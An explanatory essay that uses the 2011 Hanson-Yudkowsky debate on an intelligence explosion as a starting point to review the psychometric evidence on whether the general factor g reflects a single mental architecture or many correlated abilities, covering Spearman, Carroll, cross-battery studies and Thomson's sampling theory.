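# Whether human cognitive ability reflects a single general factor or a specific architectural advantage

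## What is the disagreement, and where did it start?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too. *Hive Mind*, a popular book on IQ, gives the example of a woman who scores well on vocabulary and will probably also beat the average at memorising a long list of numbers and solving a puzzle with wooden blocks. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations across mental tests the positive manifold.

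A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when people who score high on one test tend to score high on the other, near zero when the scores are largely unrelated, and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. An IQ score combines a person's results on the dozen or so tests in a full battery and compares that person with everyone else. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15 (Francis Heylighen, guest post for Brin 2013, *The Flynn Effect*). The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among tests, in a group of test-takers. It describes how people differ from one another, so a group of identical people would show no g, however able they were.

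People who are better at one kind of thinking tend to be better at others, and there are two broad explanations. All thinking may run through some core mechanism that works better in some people than in others. Or a mind may be a large collection of separate abilities that are correlated for reasons unrelated to any core mechanism. In 2011 this question became a small part of an argument about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds could make an AI system enormously powerful. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought that such insights were rare and that the correlations between human abilities gave little reason to expect them.

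### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the matter on a shared blog in 2008, and again in person on 29 June 2011, for about ninety minutes before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In the transcript, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2011), *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson recalls the motion as saying that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. In an intelligence explosion, an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs an even better one, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it.

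Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against. Hanson claimed a "win" (his quotation marks) and added that contrarians usually win such debates. The result is even weaker evidence than his remark suggests, because twenty fewer people voted the second time and the margin moved by only six. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a thread on the forum Less Wrong, doubted that anyone could name a winner from such figures. The moderator, who called the tally "highly unscientific", interpreted the missing votes as a rise in the number of undecided people.

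Yudkowsky had in mind "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team adds a few insights to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI soon surpasses everyone else. Hanson did not rule this out, but he thought it much less likely. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of their 2008 exchange, printed in the same book as the transcript, the chance that a single hand-coded AI will suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful is below 1% for Hanson and above 10% for Yudkowsky.

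Hanson traced the gap to a disagreement over architecture and content. In a laptop, architecture is how the machine is organised and what procedures it runs, such as whether its search program reads every file from start to finish or looks words up in an index. Content is what the laptop has stored, such as documents, maps and dictionaries. A third category, the resource parameter, is a quantity such as clock speed or power supply that affects every task without changing the architecture.

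Suppose an office owns a hundred laptops of the same model, with the same programs and files, but their owners have chosen different power-saving settings. If someone timed them on a file search, a photo edit and a large spreadsheet, the slow laptops would be slow at all three. The times would correlate strongly, and a statistician could extract a general factor from them, even though every laptop has the same programs.

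Hanson thought a mind was powerful because of its content. He compared it to New York, which is a great city because of the thousands of particular things in it. He thought nobody would leave New York for a better-planned city in an empty desert. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. When he was asked, in effect, how much of the design was still missing, he guessed about ten more insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality, and admitted that this was one of his more intuitive judgements.

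Hanson and Yudkowsky drew the line between architecture and content in slightly different places. Hanson counted routines and strategies as content, and told Yudkowsky that if something came in a million little pieces, one of them might call it architecture and the other content. The size of the pieces therefore matters more than what they are called. Hanson was mainly asking whether one or two changes could make a head "vastly, vastly more powerful".

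### What they said about IQ

IQ came up late, in an exchange about employees. Hanson said that a firm's staff are useful because they have learned particular jobs, not only because they are smart in general. Yudkowsky answered that Jane Street first had to find very smart people and then teach them. He guessed that the firm would fall in the rankings if it tried to train people thirty IQ points lower to do the same work. Thirty points is two standard deviations, roughly the distance from the average person to the top 2 or 3%. Yudkowsky called that difference tiny compared with what an engineer could do by adding new brain areas.

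If a modest difference within the human range is worth so much in practice, a change of design might be worth a great deal more. Yudkowsky supported this argument with a guess about one firm and offered no data. He also didn't establish what the thirty points consist of. They may not reflect a difference in design, since identical laptops on different power settings would also differ usefully in output.

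Hanson explained that psychologists get g by factor analysis, a technique for finding the dimension that accounts for the most correlation across different tasks. He argued that finding such a dimension among actual humans does not mean there is some abstract thing an engineer could build into a machine. Many things could plausibly cause the correlation, he said, and he gave two examples. People who are smart in some ways may have children with people who are smart in other ways, or some minds may follow an overall strategy of devoting more resources to different kinds of task.

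The remark about strategy is hard to interpret. A person who shifts a fixed amount of mental resources from words to shapes gets better at shapes and worse at words, which would lower the correlation between the two. For strategy to produce positive correlations across all tests (the positive manifold), some people must devote more resources to thinking overall.

Yudkowsky disputed neither candidate, but asked why humans had pulled ahead of every other species, when there might have been twenty species each good at something different. Hanson granted that something had changed with humans, but denied that this implied a vast range of better minds reachable by rearranging the architecture. By this point Hanson was talking about why one person outscores another, while Yudkowsky was talking about why one species outperforms the rest.

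Yudkowsky returned to g once more in his closing remarks, where he argued against the belief that the causes of intelligence divide into many small pieces that different groups develop in different places, so that nobody gets far ahead. He mentioned the missing twenty species again, and then g, which he called "pretty weak evidence, but it exists". He added that the people who talk about g seemed to be predicting experiments better than the people who had talked about multiple intelligences. *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which a Less Wrong member typed up separately from the recording, also has "pretty weak evidence", so the phrase is probably not a transcription error.

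His verdict on multiple intelligences had some history behind it. *Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 2011), a guide that *New Scientist* published three days after the debate, describes an early version of the same disagreement. Charles Spearman championed a general factor, g, and Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary abilities" in its place, but Thurstone eventually conceded that g was common to all seven. This supports the existence of a general factor but doesn't explain what produces it, which was Hanson's question.

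Hanson published his own account on 3 July. *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that very powerful insights into brain architecture remain undiscovered. The first is a "strong common IQ factor". The other five are the many specific failings of human reasoning, human dominance over chimpanzees, chimpanzees' inability to work as scientists, the invention of science, and the habits of researchers who work on general AI.

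The list and the transcript are strictly consistent, since a strong factor can be weak evidence, but they differ in emphasis. Yudkowsky had raised g as a minor point against the view that intelligence is many small pieces, and Hanson turned it into a reason to expect powerful discoveries. The first point lends some support to the second, because large improvements are easier to imagine in something with a few major parts than in something with a million minor ones. But someone who had read only the blog post would think Yudkowsky relied on IQ much more than he did. In a later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky summarised the core of his case for large gains from better cognitive algorithms. He relied on the evolution of hominid brains and the experimental record of human reasoning errors, and did not mention g in that summary.

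### From correlated abilities to a more powerful AI

Neither man wrote out the argument that Hanson was answering. Here is a reconstruction, with each step resting on the one before:

1. Correlation: across people, scores on different mental tests correlate positively.

2. Common cause: they correlate because some one thing in each mind contributes to every task.

3. Architecture: that thing is a feature of how the mind is organised, as opposed to an amount of something.

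4. Headroom: there are further architectural features, at least as powerful, that no human has and no researcher has yet discovered.

5. Use: an AI project could find such a feature, build it in, and gain on nearly all mental tasks at once.

(To get from here to the motion one must also suppose that rivals cannot quickly copy the discovery.)

Hanson accepted the correlation. His reply on IQ in *Debating Yudkowsky* is two sentences long. The first lists three possible causes of the correlations: assortative mating, complementarities between abilities, and a resource parameter somewhere in the brain's chemistry. The second is about architecture. He gave no data or model, and his only reference was a link to the Wikipedia article on assortative mating. This lack of support is partly understandable, because he was answering six points in a blog post. Speaking four days earlier, he had mentioned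 assortative mating but not complementarities, and had described a strategy of devoting resources rather than a resource in the brain's chemistry.

Assortative mating is the tendency of partners to resemble each other. Hanson's argument requires a cross-trait form, in which people who are good with words tend to pair off with people who are good with shapes. Their children tend to inherit both advantages, so over generations the two abilities come to correlate in the population, even though separate genes may still build separate mechanisms for each. If the positive manifold arose this way, the inference from correlation to a common cause would fail, and g would not correspond to anything inside a mind.

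Complementarities between abilities would undermine the same step of the argument in a different way. If a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and practice in mathematics then helps the child learn other skills, abilities that began independent would become correlated without a core mechanism behind them. Hanson may have meant something closer to the economic sense of the word, in which two abilities are worth more together than apart, so people who have one put more effort into acquiring the other. He did not elaborate, and the two versions would need different evidence.

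The inference from correlated abilities to a common cause needs defending. *General intelligence* (2018) compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to lift heavier weights, but fitness is a combination of lung capacity, muscle strength, energy efficiency and so on, not a single organ or variable.

Another objection is that g reflects the supply of some resource in brain chemistry. This accepts that a common cause contributes to every task, but rejects the inference from that cause to architecture. The distinction matters for the motion because Hanson did not count the advantages of silicon as architectural insights, since every competing team has them. If g turned out to reflect the supply of a resource, the closest lesson for AI would be to buy more hardware, which rivals can also do. Yudkowsky expected less from that approach, and in his later report he predicted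 that better algorithms would bring greater returns than speed. He also observed that the dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons.

Yudkowsky's own argument raises a further difficulty for the step to architecture. After listing his causes, Hanson said there is little reason to believe high-IQ people have an architectural feature that low-IQ people lack. Yudkowsky had said much the same early in the debate. He told the audience that, barring brain damage or a specific genetic deficit, everyone they had ever met had all the same machinery as they did. He reasoned that if a complex mechanism needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, the whole mechanism assembles in only 0.5 to the tenth power of cases, about 0.1%. Evolution therefore cannot keep complex machinery that only half of a sexually reproducing species has.

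This argument allows for simple differences that each depend on a single gene, but it rules out the strongest version of the architectural step, in which bright people have a complex mechanism that others lack. Yudkowsky could still hold that g shows human thinking to be fairly unified, with every task using the same few major systems, and that people differ in how well those systems run. On that reading, g is evidence about the design that people share. This reading is compatible with Hanson's resource parameter, since how well a shared system runs may depend on the resources it gets.

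Even if all three explanations were false and g came entirely from architectural differences between people, it would not follow that better designs exist above the human range or that anyone is close to finding them. Both men had other grounds for their views on that. Hanson pointed to the economic literature in which most innovation consists of many small gains, and Yudkowsky to the distance between humans and chimpanzees. If Hanson is right about g, Yudkowsky loses only one of his six reasons, and by his own account a weak one.

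How weak depends on a ratio, which Bayes' rule makes explicit:

odds on an architectural cause, after seeing the positive manifold = odds before × P(positive manifold | architectural cause) ÷ P(positive manifold | Hanson's causes)

If Hanson's causes would produce the positive manifold about as reliably as an architectural cause would, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and g should hardly change anyone's mind. "Pretty weak evidence" corresponds to a ratio somewhat above 1. By naming three possible causes, Hanson showed at most that the positive manifold could arise without an architectural cause. To bring the ratio near 1, he would have had to show that assortative mating, complementarity or a shared resource could produce correlations as strong and widespread as those psychologists measure, which he did not try to do.

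## How strong is the common factor across mental tests?

Psychologists have been measuring the positive manifold since 1904, when Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and their skill at telling pitches apart. Every pair correlated positively. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and the lowest figure was 0.40, between music and pitch discrimination. Oddly, pitch discrimination correlated better with classics (0.66) than with music. Spearman concluded that every mental task draws on one general ability and on a specific ability of its own.

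### The one-factor model

Spearman's model fits on one line:

test score = loading × g + specific part

Scores and g are both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loading of 0.8 means that people one standard deviation above average on g will, on average, score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the test. The specific part is the rest of the score, which Spearman assumed is uncorrelated with g and with the specific part of any other test.

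If so, two tests correlate only because of g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and digit recall 0.5. Then:

- vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and digit recall correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- arithmetic and digit recall correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Researchers observe only the correlations, so they have to calculate the loadings from them. To find the square of vocabulary's loading, they multiply the two correlations that involve vocabulary and divide by the remaining one: 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35 = 0.64.

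That square is also the share of variance that g accounts for. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much people's scores differ. In this example, g accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary, 49% in arithmetic and 25% in digit recall, an average of 46%. Some researchers instead use principal components analysis, which does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. For the same three correlations, its first component accounts for 63% of the variance, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable.

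Mental tests have an average loading of about 0.6 on g, and most estimates of g's share of the variance fall between 25 and 50%, depending on the tests and on who takes them. A person's abilities can therefore still be quite uneven. If two tests correlate at 0.40, people who score two standard deviations above average on one will, on average, score only 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other.

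A full battery measures g much better than a single test does, because the parts of the scores specific to each test tend to cancel out in the total. Under the one-factor model, the total of twelve tests that each load at 0.6 correlates with g at 0.93. On David Wechsler's widely used IQ tests, the full-scale score correlates with estimates of g at more than 0.95. Yudkowsky's thirty IQ points would therefore be largely a difference in g, even though g accounts for less than half of the variance on a typical test.

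### Broad abilities and specific skills

The one-factor model makes a testable prediction about any four tests. If they are split into two pairs, the correlation within one pair multiplied by the correlation within the other should give the same product for all three possible splits. The products for Spearman's four school subjects are fairly close, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

Larger sets of tests fit the model less well. Cyril Burt and other psychologists found that some pairs of tests correlate much more strongly than their loadings on g predict. In a Scottish sample that took a Wechsler battery, for example, copying patterns with blocks had a loading of 0.70 and putting together cut-up figures had one of 0.56. The model predicts a correlation of 0.39 between the two tests, but the actual correlation was 0.58. Both tests are spatial, so people who are good at one do better on the other than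 g alone predicts.

Psychologists dealt with this by adding a level between g and the individual tests. In the version most of them now use, g is at the top, above about eight broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom level consists of specific skills, such as knowing the meanings of words. Researchers have identified more than 80 of these skills, according to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025).

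In this hierarchy, a test's loading on g is its correlation with a broad ability multiplied by that ability's correlation with g. If g correlates with a broad verbal ability at 0.8, and a vocabulary test correlates with that ability at 0.9, the test loads on g at 0.72. Two such tests would correlate with each other at 0.81, well above the 0.52 expected if they shared only g.

The American psychologist John Carroll supplied the main evidence for the hierarchy in 1993, when he published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) describes the reanalysis as a decade-long "retirement" project that gave the field its first empirically grounded classification of abilities. Carroll put g at the top, though he might have been inclined to side with Spearman's old opponent, Thurstone. In *An Alternative, Thurstonian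 View of Intelligence* (Carroll, 1994), he called Thurstone his "chief role model and erstwhile mentor" in factor analysis.

Psychologists disagree most about the top level. Raymond Cattell and John Horn, whose work on broad abilities overlaps heavily with Carroll's, rejected a single overarching factor (*Giftedness*, 2026). But Canivez and Watkins (2010) cite three studies of Wechsler's test for children in which this general factor, g, accounted for much more of the variance than the broad abilities did. Exact shares at this level need some caution. Benson, Beaujean and colleagues (2018) revisited Carroll's work in *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, then had to correct most of the figures in two columns of a results table on the strength of g and the broad abilities.

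### Do different batteries measure the same g?

Carroll found a general factor, g, in one data set after another, but the data sets used different tests and different people, so it might not have been the same factor each time. Thurstone argued that g is just the average of whatever abilities a battery happens to cover, which would make it change from battery to battery, and Horn made a similar objection. Carroll himself accepted that the nature of a general factor depends partly on the tests from which it is derived.

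To find out, researchers have to give several batteries of tests to the same people. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave 436 adults 42 tests from three batteries over six days. The participants, aged 18 to 79, were mostly twins who had grown up apart, along with their relatives and spouses. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules in sequences of letters, and another emphasised patterns and shapes. The third was Wechsler's adult test, in which people mostly answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. No task appeared in more than one battery.

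Johnson and colleagues extracted a separate g from each of the three batteries and found that these correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with a single g for all 42 tests fitted the data about as well as a model with three. Earlier researchers had reported similar correlations after extracting g from one set of tests by several methods, but Johnson and colleagues point out that this result is almost mathematically guaranteed. Any two weighted totals of the same large set of positively correlated tests will correlate near 1 if all the weights are positive. Their own result avoids this problem because each battery contained different tasks.

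Johnson and other colleagues repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008), using 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The g correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as 0.77. That test consists of four very similar pattern-completion puzzles. Thurstone's objection therefore seems to hold only for narrow batteries.

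This is good evidence that g does not depend on one test maker's choice of puzzles, but much weaker evidence about what g is. The batteries would agree just as closely if g were a mixture of many separate abilities and every broad battery covered most of them. Johnson and colleagues say their findings do not clarify g's biological basis.

The 2004 data also give a good idea of what g leaves out. Loadings ran from 0.31, for tracing a path through a grid of dots, to 0.85, for working out relationships in a family tree. Squared and averaged, they put g's share of the variance at 38%. Some of the rest is measurement error, since people would get a slightly different score if they took the same test again. The amount varies a lot:

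| Test | From g | Measurement error | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (multiple choice) | 66% | 4% | 30% |
| Immediate visual memory | 30% | 42% | 28% |

The error figures are approximate because they come from an earlier sample that took the same battery. In both tests, though, more than a quarter of the variance reflects real differences between people that g does not capture. Johnson and colleagues insist that this variance isn't noise, since the same narrower abilities, such as facility with numbers and memory span, appeared in more than one battery.

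### Evidence from outside the West

Most of the classic studies tested people in Western countries, where almost everyone has spent years at school taking written tests. If the positive manifold came from that experience, it might weaken or disappear elsewhere. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, used the same method to reanalyse 97 samples totalling 52,340 people. The first analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several factors, which reduced to one when Warne and Burningham analysed the correlations between them. The first factor accounted for an average of 45.9% of the variance across samples, with a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points.

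Two things make this more convincing. First, Warne and Burningham chose their rules for counting factors in advance, and the choice of rules can make g easier or harder to find. Second, sceptics of g had collected some of the data, as Warne points out in his 2019 notes on the paper on the annotation site Hypothes.is. The sceptics' tests were the most likely to show independent abilities if such abilities were easy to find.

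The 23 samples that needed another round of analysis add less evidence for a general factor than they might seem to, because when a sample yields only two factors and they correlate, a single factor will always summarise them. Half the samples had 170 people or fewer, and small samples often cannot reveal extra factors. The choice of tests also affects how much of the variance the general factor accounts for. The sample with the strongest general factor, which accounted for 86.3% of the variance, used only four tests, three of them written verbal tests. Fradera (2018), in *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*, adds that the general factors found in different data sets need not be the same factor, although he thinks a single shared factor is the obvious explanation.

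These doubts apply less to the basic pattern of positive correlations. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports that 217 adults in Ecuador took eleven tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive and large.

### Theories of independent abilities

Thurstone's seven primary abilities were the first serious alternative to g. In factor analysis, many different sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well, and some of them do not include g. Thurstone at first required his factors to be uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them regardless of the data. When he dropped that requirement, his abilities correlated with one another, and he eventually conceded that a general factor could summarise those correlations too.

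Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences proposes up to nine independent intelligences, including linguistic, mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily ones. Tests of several of these intelligences correlate positively, whereas tests of independent abilities should correlate at about zero. Gardner replied that the tests share a format and all require some language and logic. His critics answered that IQ batteries include spatial and hands-on tasks. They also pointed to very simple tasks, such as pressing a button as soon as a light comes on, which need no logical reasoning and still correlate with IQ.

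Gardner's theory is more convincing about abilities that IQ tests don't measure. Success in professional sport depends a great deal on such abilities, and the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different tests correlate positively, concerns only mental tests. But calling athletic talent an intelligence doesn't explain why scores on mental tests correlate.

In *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), the neuroscientist Adam Hampshire and colleagues tried to split g with brain imaging. They scanned sixteen volunteers doing twelve tests and used the scores of about 44,600 people who had taken the same tests online. They identified separate components for short-term memory, reasoning and verbal ability, and matched them to different brain networks. On their account, g appears because most tests use more than one network.

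Hampshire and colleagues' analysis was limited, like Thurstone's early work, by keeping the components uncorrelated. When Michael Ashton and two colleagues reanalysed the correlations in 2014, a model with g at the top fitted better than one in which each test blended independent abilities. The scans show which parts of the brain work on a task, whereas g concerns why some people do better than others. Two networks could be in different places and still both work well in the same people. Sixteen volunteers are also too few to measure how such differences correlate. The general idea that tests correlate because each one uses several abilities does not depend on these data and is much older than Hampshire and colleagues' paper.

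### Weaker correlations among high scorers

The general factor accounts for more of the variance in test scores among people of lower ability. Spearman reported in 1927 that twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.78 among 22 children with learning difficulties and 0.47 among 78 other children. His groups were too small to prove much, but Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel found the same pattern in Wechsler's tests in 1989. Correlations averaged about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 and about 0.4 among those with IQs above 122.

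Dividing people into groups by IQ is a poor method because the cut-offs are arbitrary and selecting people by their total score itself changes the correlations. In 2009 Elliot Tucker-Drob avoided this by using a model that let each test's relation to g change gradually as ability rose. From a nationally representative American sample, he estimated that g accounts for about 75% of the variance in seven abilities among adults with very low IQs and about 30% among those with very high IQs (loadings of roughly 0.87 and 0.55). Diego Blum and Heinz Holling later pooled the results of earlier studies and found a smaller change, estimating that the average correlation falls by about 0.15 when a group's average IQ rises by thirty points.

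Part of the effect could come from the tests themselves. If a test is too easy for able people, many of them will get nearly full marks, and their scores will vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. Still, the pattern makes g look more like a shared bottleneck than something that matters more as ability rises. When people lack something that every task needs, they do worse on all of the tasks, and once they have enough of it, other differences between them matter more.

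This bears on Yudkowsky's example of Jane Street, where almost everyone is probably well above average. Among people like that, g predicts less well who will be best at a particular task. It can still distinguish them from the general population, because correlations within a group don't measure how far that group is from everyone else.

### One g or two?

In Johnson and colleagues' data, the three vocabulary tests, which mostly measure what people have learned, had higher loadings on g (0.81 or 0.82) than Raven's Progressive Matrices (0.67), a test in which people find the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Yet psychologists often assume that g is closest to reasoning about unfamiliar problems and that Raven's test is the best single measure of it.

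Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, take this puzzle as evidence for two general factors. They reanalysed data from Jacqueline Caemmerer and colleagues (2020) on 66 tests from six batteries, taken by 3,927 young people aged 6 to 18. At the level of broad abilities, g correlated at 0.99 with reasoning and 0.81 with acquired knowledge. At the level of individual tests, however, the knowledge tests had the higher average loading on g, at 0.71 compared with 0.66 for the reasoning tests. Sarraf and colleagues propose that one g is a real mental capacity closely tied to reasoning, and that the other is a summary of many separate influences on the brain and shows up most clearly in knowledge tests.

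A single g can produce both results. A test's loading on g is the product of two links, one between the test and its broad ability and one between that ability and g. For knowledge tests, dividing the average loading on g (0.71) by the broad ability's link to g (0.81) gives an average link of about 0.88 between test and ability. The same calculation for reasoning gives 0.67. Knowledge tests therefore correlate more strongly with one another than reasoning tests do, which makes up for the broad knowledge ability's weaker link to g. That difference needs explaining, but it does not require another general factor.

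Sarraf and colleagues also mapped the correlations as networks, in which the knowledge tests had 97% of the possible links, compared with 55% for the reasoning tests. This mostly restates the finding that knowledge tests resemble one another.

Their remaining evidence comes from four genetic data sets, in which they looked for genetic influences on each test that did not pass through the ordinary g. On average, these influences were slightly stronger for knowledge tests, but one data set showed no such difference. About 92% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the data sets rather than sampling error. Two of the researchers also used their own judgment to classify the tests as knowledge or reasoning.

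The statistics also have problems. Sarraf and colleagues report that 14 of 20 tests in one data set showed positive effects, and give the probability of this by chance as 0.037. That is the probability of exactly 14, whereas the usual calculation, for 14 or more, gives 0.058, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. In another data set they report a probability below 0.0001 for an estimate of 0.122 with a standard error of 0.048, but those numbers imply a probability of about 0.01. The paper is a reasonable challenge to the idea that g is simply reasoning ability, but it is weak evidence for two general factors.

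### Did g theorists make better predictions?

The evidence so far supports Yudkowsky's decision to rate the predictions of g theorists above those of multiple-intelligences theorists. Someone who believed in g in 1904 would have expected new mental tests to correlate positively with old ones, broad batteries to rank people in much the same order, and the pattern to hold outside Europe and North America. Gardner's theory of independent intelligences implies near-zero correlations between tests of different intelligences, which researchers have not found.

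Another rival theory, from Cattell and Horn, implied that genes influence reasoning more than they influence acquired knowledge. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) note that studies have repeatedly contradicted this, as Horn himself acknowledged.

But g theorists have had failures too. Spearman's most precise prediction, that one factor would account for all the correlations, turned out to be false, which is why the hierarchy has a middle level. He later claimed only that g enters into every test, citing the positive correlations as proof. That claim is much harder to refute, because factor analysis produces a general factor from any set of tests that all correlate positively.

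Gardner's theory is one of the few that the positive manifold contradicts outright, so refuting it shows that abilities are correlated, but not that one thing causes the correlations. Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson expected the same positive correlations as Spearman did. *A gaggle of g's* recounts that Thomson still thought g was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

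## Can a general factor appear without a general ability?

In 1914 Godfrey Thomson used dice to imitate mental tests. *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) describes ten imaginary tests whose scores depended on 145 dice, each standing for a separate influence on performance. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test each and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each, so none corresponded to a general ability.

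Thomson and his students threw the dice 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class, and treated the totals as marks. He then applied Spearman's check for a general factor, which uses a table of the correlations between tests, with a column for each test. If one factor causes all the correlations, the columns should rise and fall together, and the correlation between them should be close to 1 after a correction for small samples. For the dice marks, the corrected correlation between columns averaged 1.04 (the correction can push the figure above 1), so they met Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

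Spearman reasoned that without a general factor, tests would fall into separate groups, with high correlations inside each group and low ones between groups. Thomson pointed out that this assumes the groups don't overlap. If one ability helps with tests A, B and C, and another helps with C, D and E, then C correlates with tests in both groups, and the groups are no longer separate.

Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and after Spearman complained, he admitted that the arrangement was not random. He claimed only that Spearman's check could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping narrower ones. As far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

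### Drawing processes at random

Thomson later replaced the hand-made arrangement with a random one. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) describes a mind as having a large number, N, of small processes, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random sample of them, and psychologists call this sampling theory. In its simplest form, the processes vary equally from person to person, a person's level on one is unrelated to their level on any other, and a test score is the sum of the person's levels on the processes that the test uses.

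Suppose test A uses a fraction p of the processes and test B uses a fraction q. Then A uses pN processes, B uses qN, and they share about pqN, because each process in A has a chance q of also being in B. The correlation is the variance they share divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

expected correlation = pqN ÷ √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

With 1,000 processes, a test that uses 30% of them draws on 300 and a test that uses 40% draws on 400. They share about 120, so their expected correlation is 120 ÷ 346, or about 0.35.

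This result equals √p × √q. In Spearman's one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so the model fits these tests perfectly with loadings of √0.3 (0.55) and √0.4 (0.63). The same is true for any number of tests.

The loading √p is also the correlation between a test and the total of all N processes. In sampling theory, g therefore measures how well a person's processes work as a whole, and no single process has to contribute to every test. If twelve tests each drew on a random 40% of 10,000 processes, any two would correlate at about 0.4, but the expected number of processes common to all twelve would be 0.17.

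Some observed correlations look too high for this theory, because two tests that correlate at 0.75 would each have to use about three quarters of the mind. Thomson answered that similar tests may draw on a smaller sub-pool of processes. Sub-pools would also explain why spatial tests, for example, correlate more strongly with one another than their loadings on g predict. But they make the theory harder to refute, since a psychologist can propose a new sub-pool for any correlation that doesn't fit.

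Spearman also objected that with so many independent processes, strengths and weaknesses would cancel out and leave people nearly equal. Thomson's theory can survive this objection, because correlations and IQ scores compare people with one another, however small the absolute differences are. Thomson himself replied that some people have many processes and others few, because of heredity, education or both. He conceded more than he needed to, because if some people have more of every kind of process, the processes are no longer independent, and whatever gave those people more of them is a common cause.

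When many processes contribute to a total, even very weak correlations among them can produce most of its variance. If 10,000 processes correlated at only 0.001, perhaps because the same genes or childhood illnesses affected them all slightly, the shared influence would account for about 90% of the variance in their total. Sampling theory shows that g could arise without a common cause, but a mind with thousands of processes would have to be almost free of shared influences for g to arise mainly that way.

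Gavan Tredoux objects in *A gaggle of g's* that Thomson merely cut g into parts. Any process in Thomson's pool can help with any test, so Tredoux thinks each one is already a small piece of general ability. He also says Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among thousands of processes and combine the results. These are reasonable criticisms of sampling theory as psychology. But whether g is one thing or the sum of ten thousand processes matters a great deal for Hanson and Yudkowsky.

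### Shalizi's critique and a reply

The statistician Cosma Shalizi brought Thomson's argument to a wider audience in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He starts from a theorem of linear algebra. If all the correlations in a table are positive, one factor always accounts for more variance than any other, and every test loads positively on it. Wim Krijnen proved a similar result for hierarchies of factors in 2004. Once psychologists know that a set of tests all correlate positively, extracting a general factor from them gives no further evidence of a single cause.

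The theorem does not determine how much of the variance the leading factor accounts for. Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, and for 29% when he kept the correlations below 0.5. Both figures are within the usual range for g in real tests.

He then simulated a version of sampling theory, with 1,000 people taking eleven tests. The tests drew at random on 500 shared abilities, and each test also drew on some abilities of its own. There were 2,766 abilities in all, each independent of the rest. In the first run, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and the scores passed a standard statistical test of whether one factor was enough. Over a thousand runs, one factor accounted for an average of 29% of the variance.

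The factor in this simulation measures a person's average level across the 500 shared abilities fairly accurately, although nothing in the simulated people sets that level. The test with the highest loading, 0.955, used 478 of those abilities, and by Thomson's mathematics its scores should correlate at about 0.95 with the total of all 500.

Shalizi acknowledged that his simulated scores fit a single factor too well, since they passed a test of fit that scores from real batteries such as Wechsler's fail. He wasn't proposing the simulation as a serious account of thought.

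He also claimed that mental tests correlate because psychologists design them to. This is the weakest part of his essay. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post written in reply, lists several batteries whose makers ignored g or hoped to avoid it:

- The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery was meant to measure nine broad abilities, and its manual had little to say about a general one. All the correlations among its 29 tests were positive, from 0.05 to 0.73.

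- J. P. Guilford, who proposed as many as 160 separate abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero. Most of his subjects were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. When George Alliger corrected for this and similar problems in 1988, the correlations were all positive.

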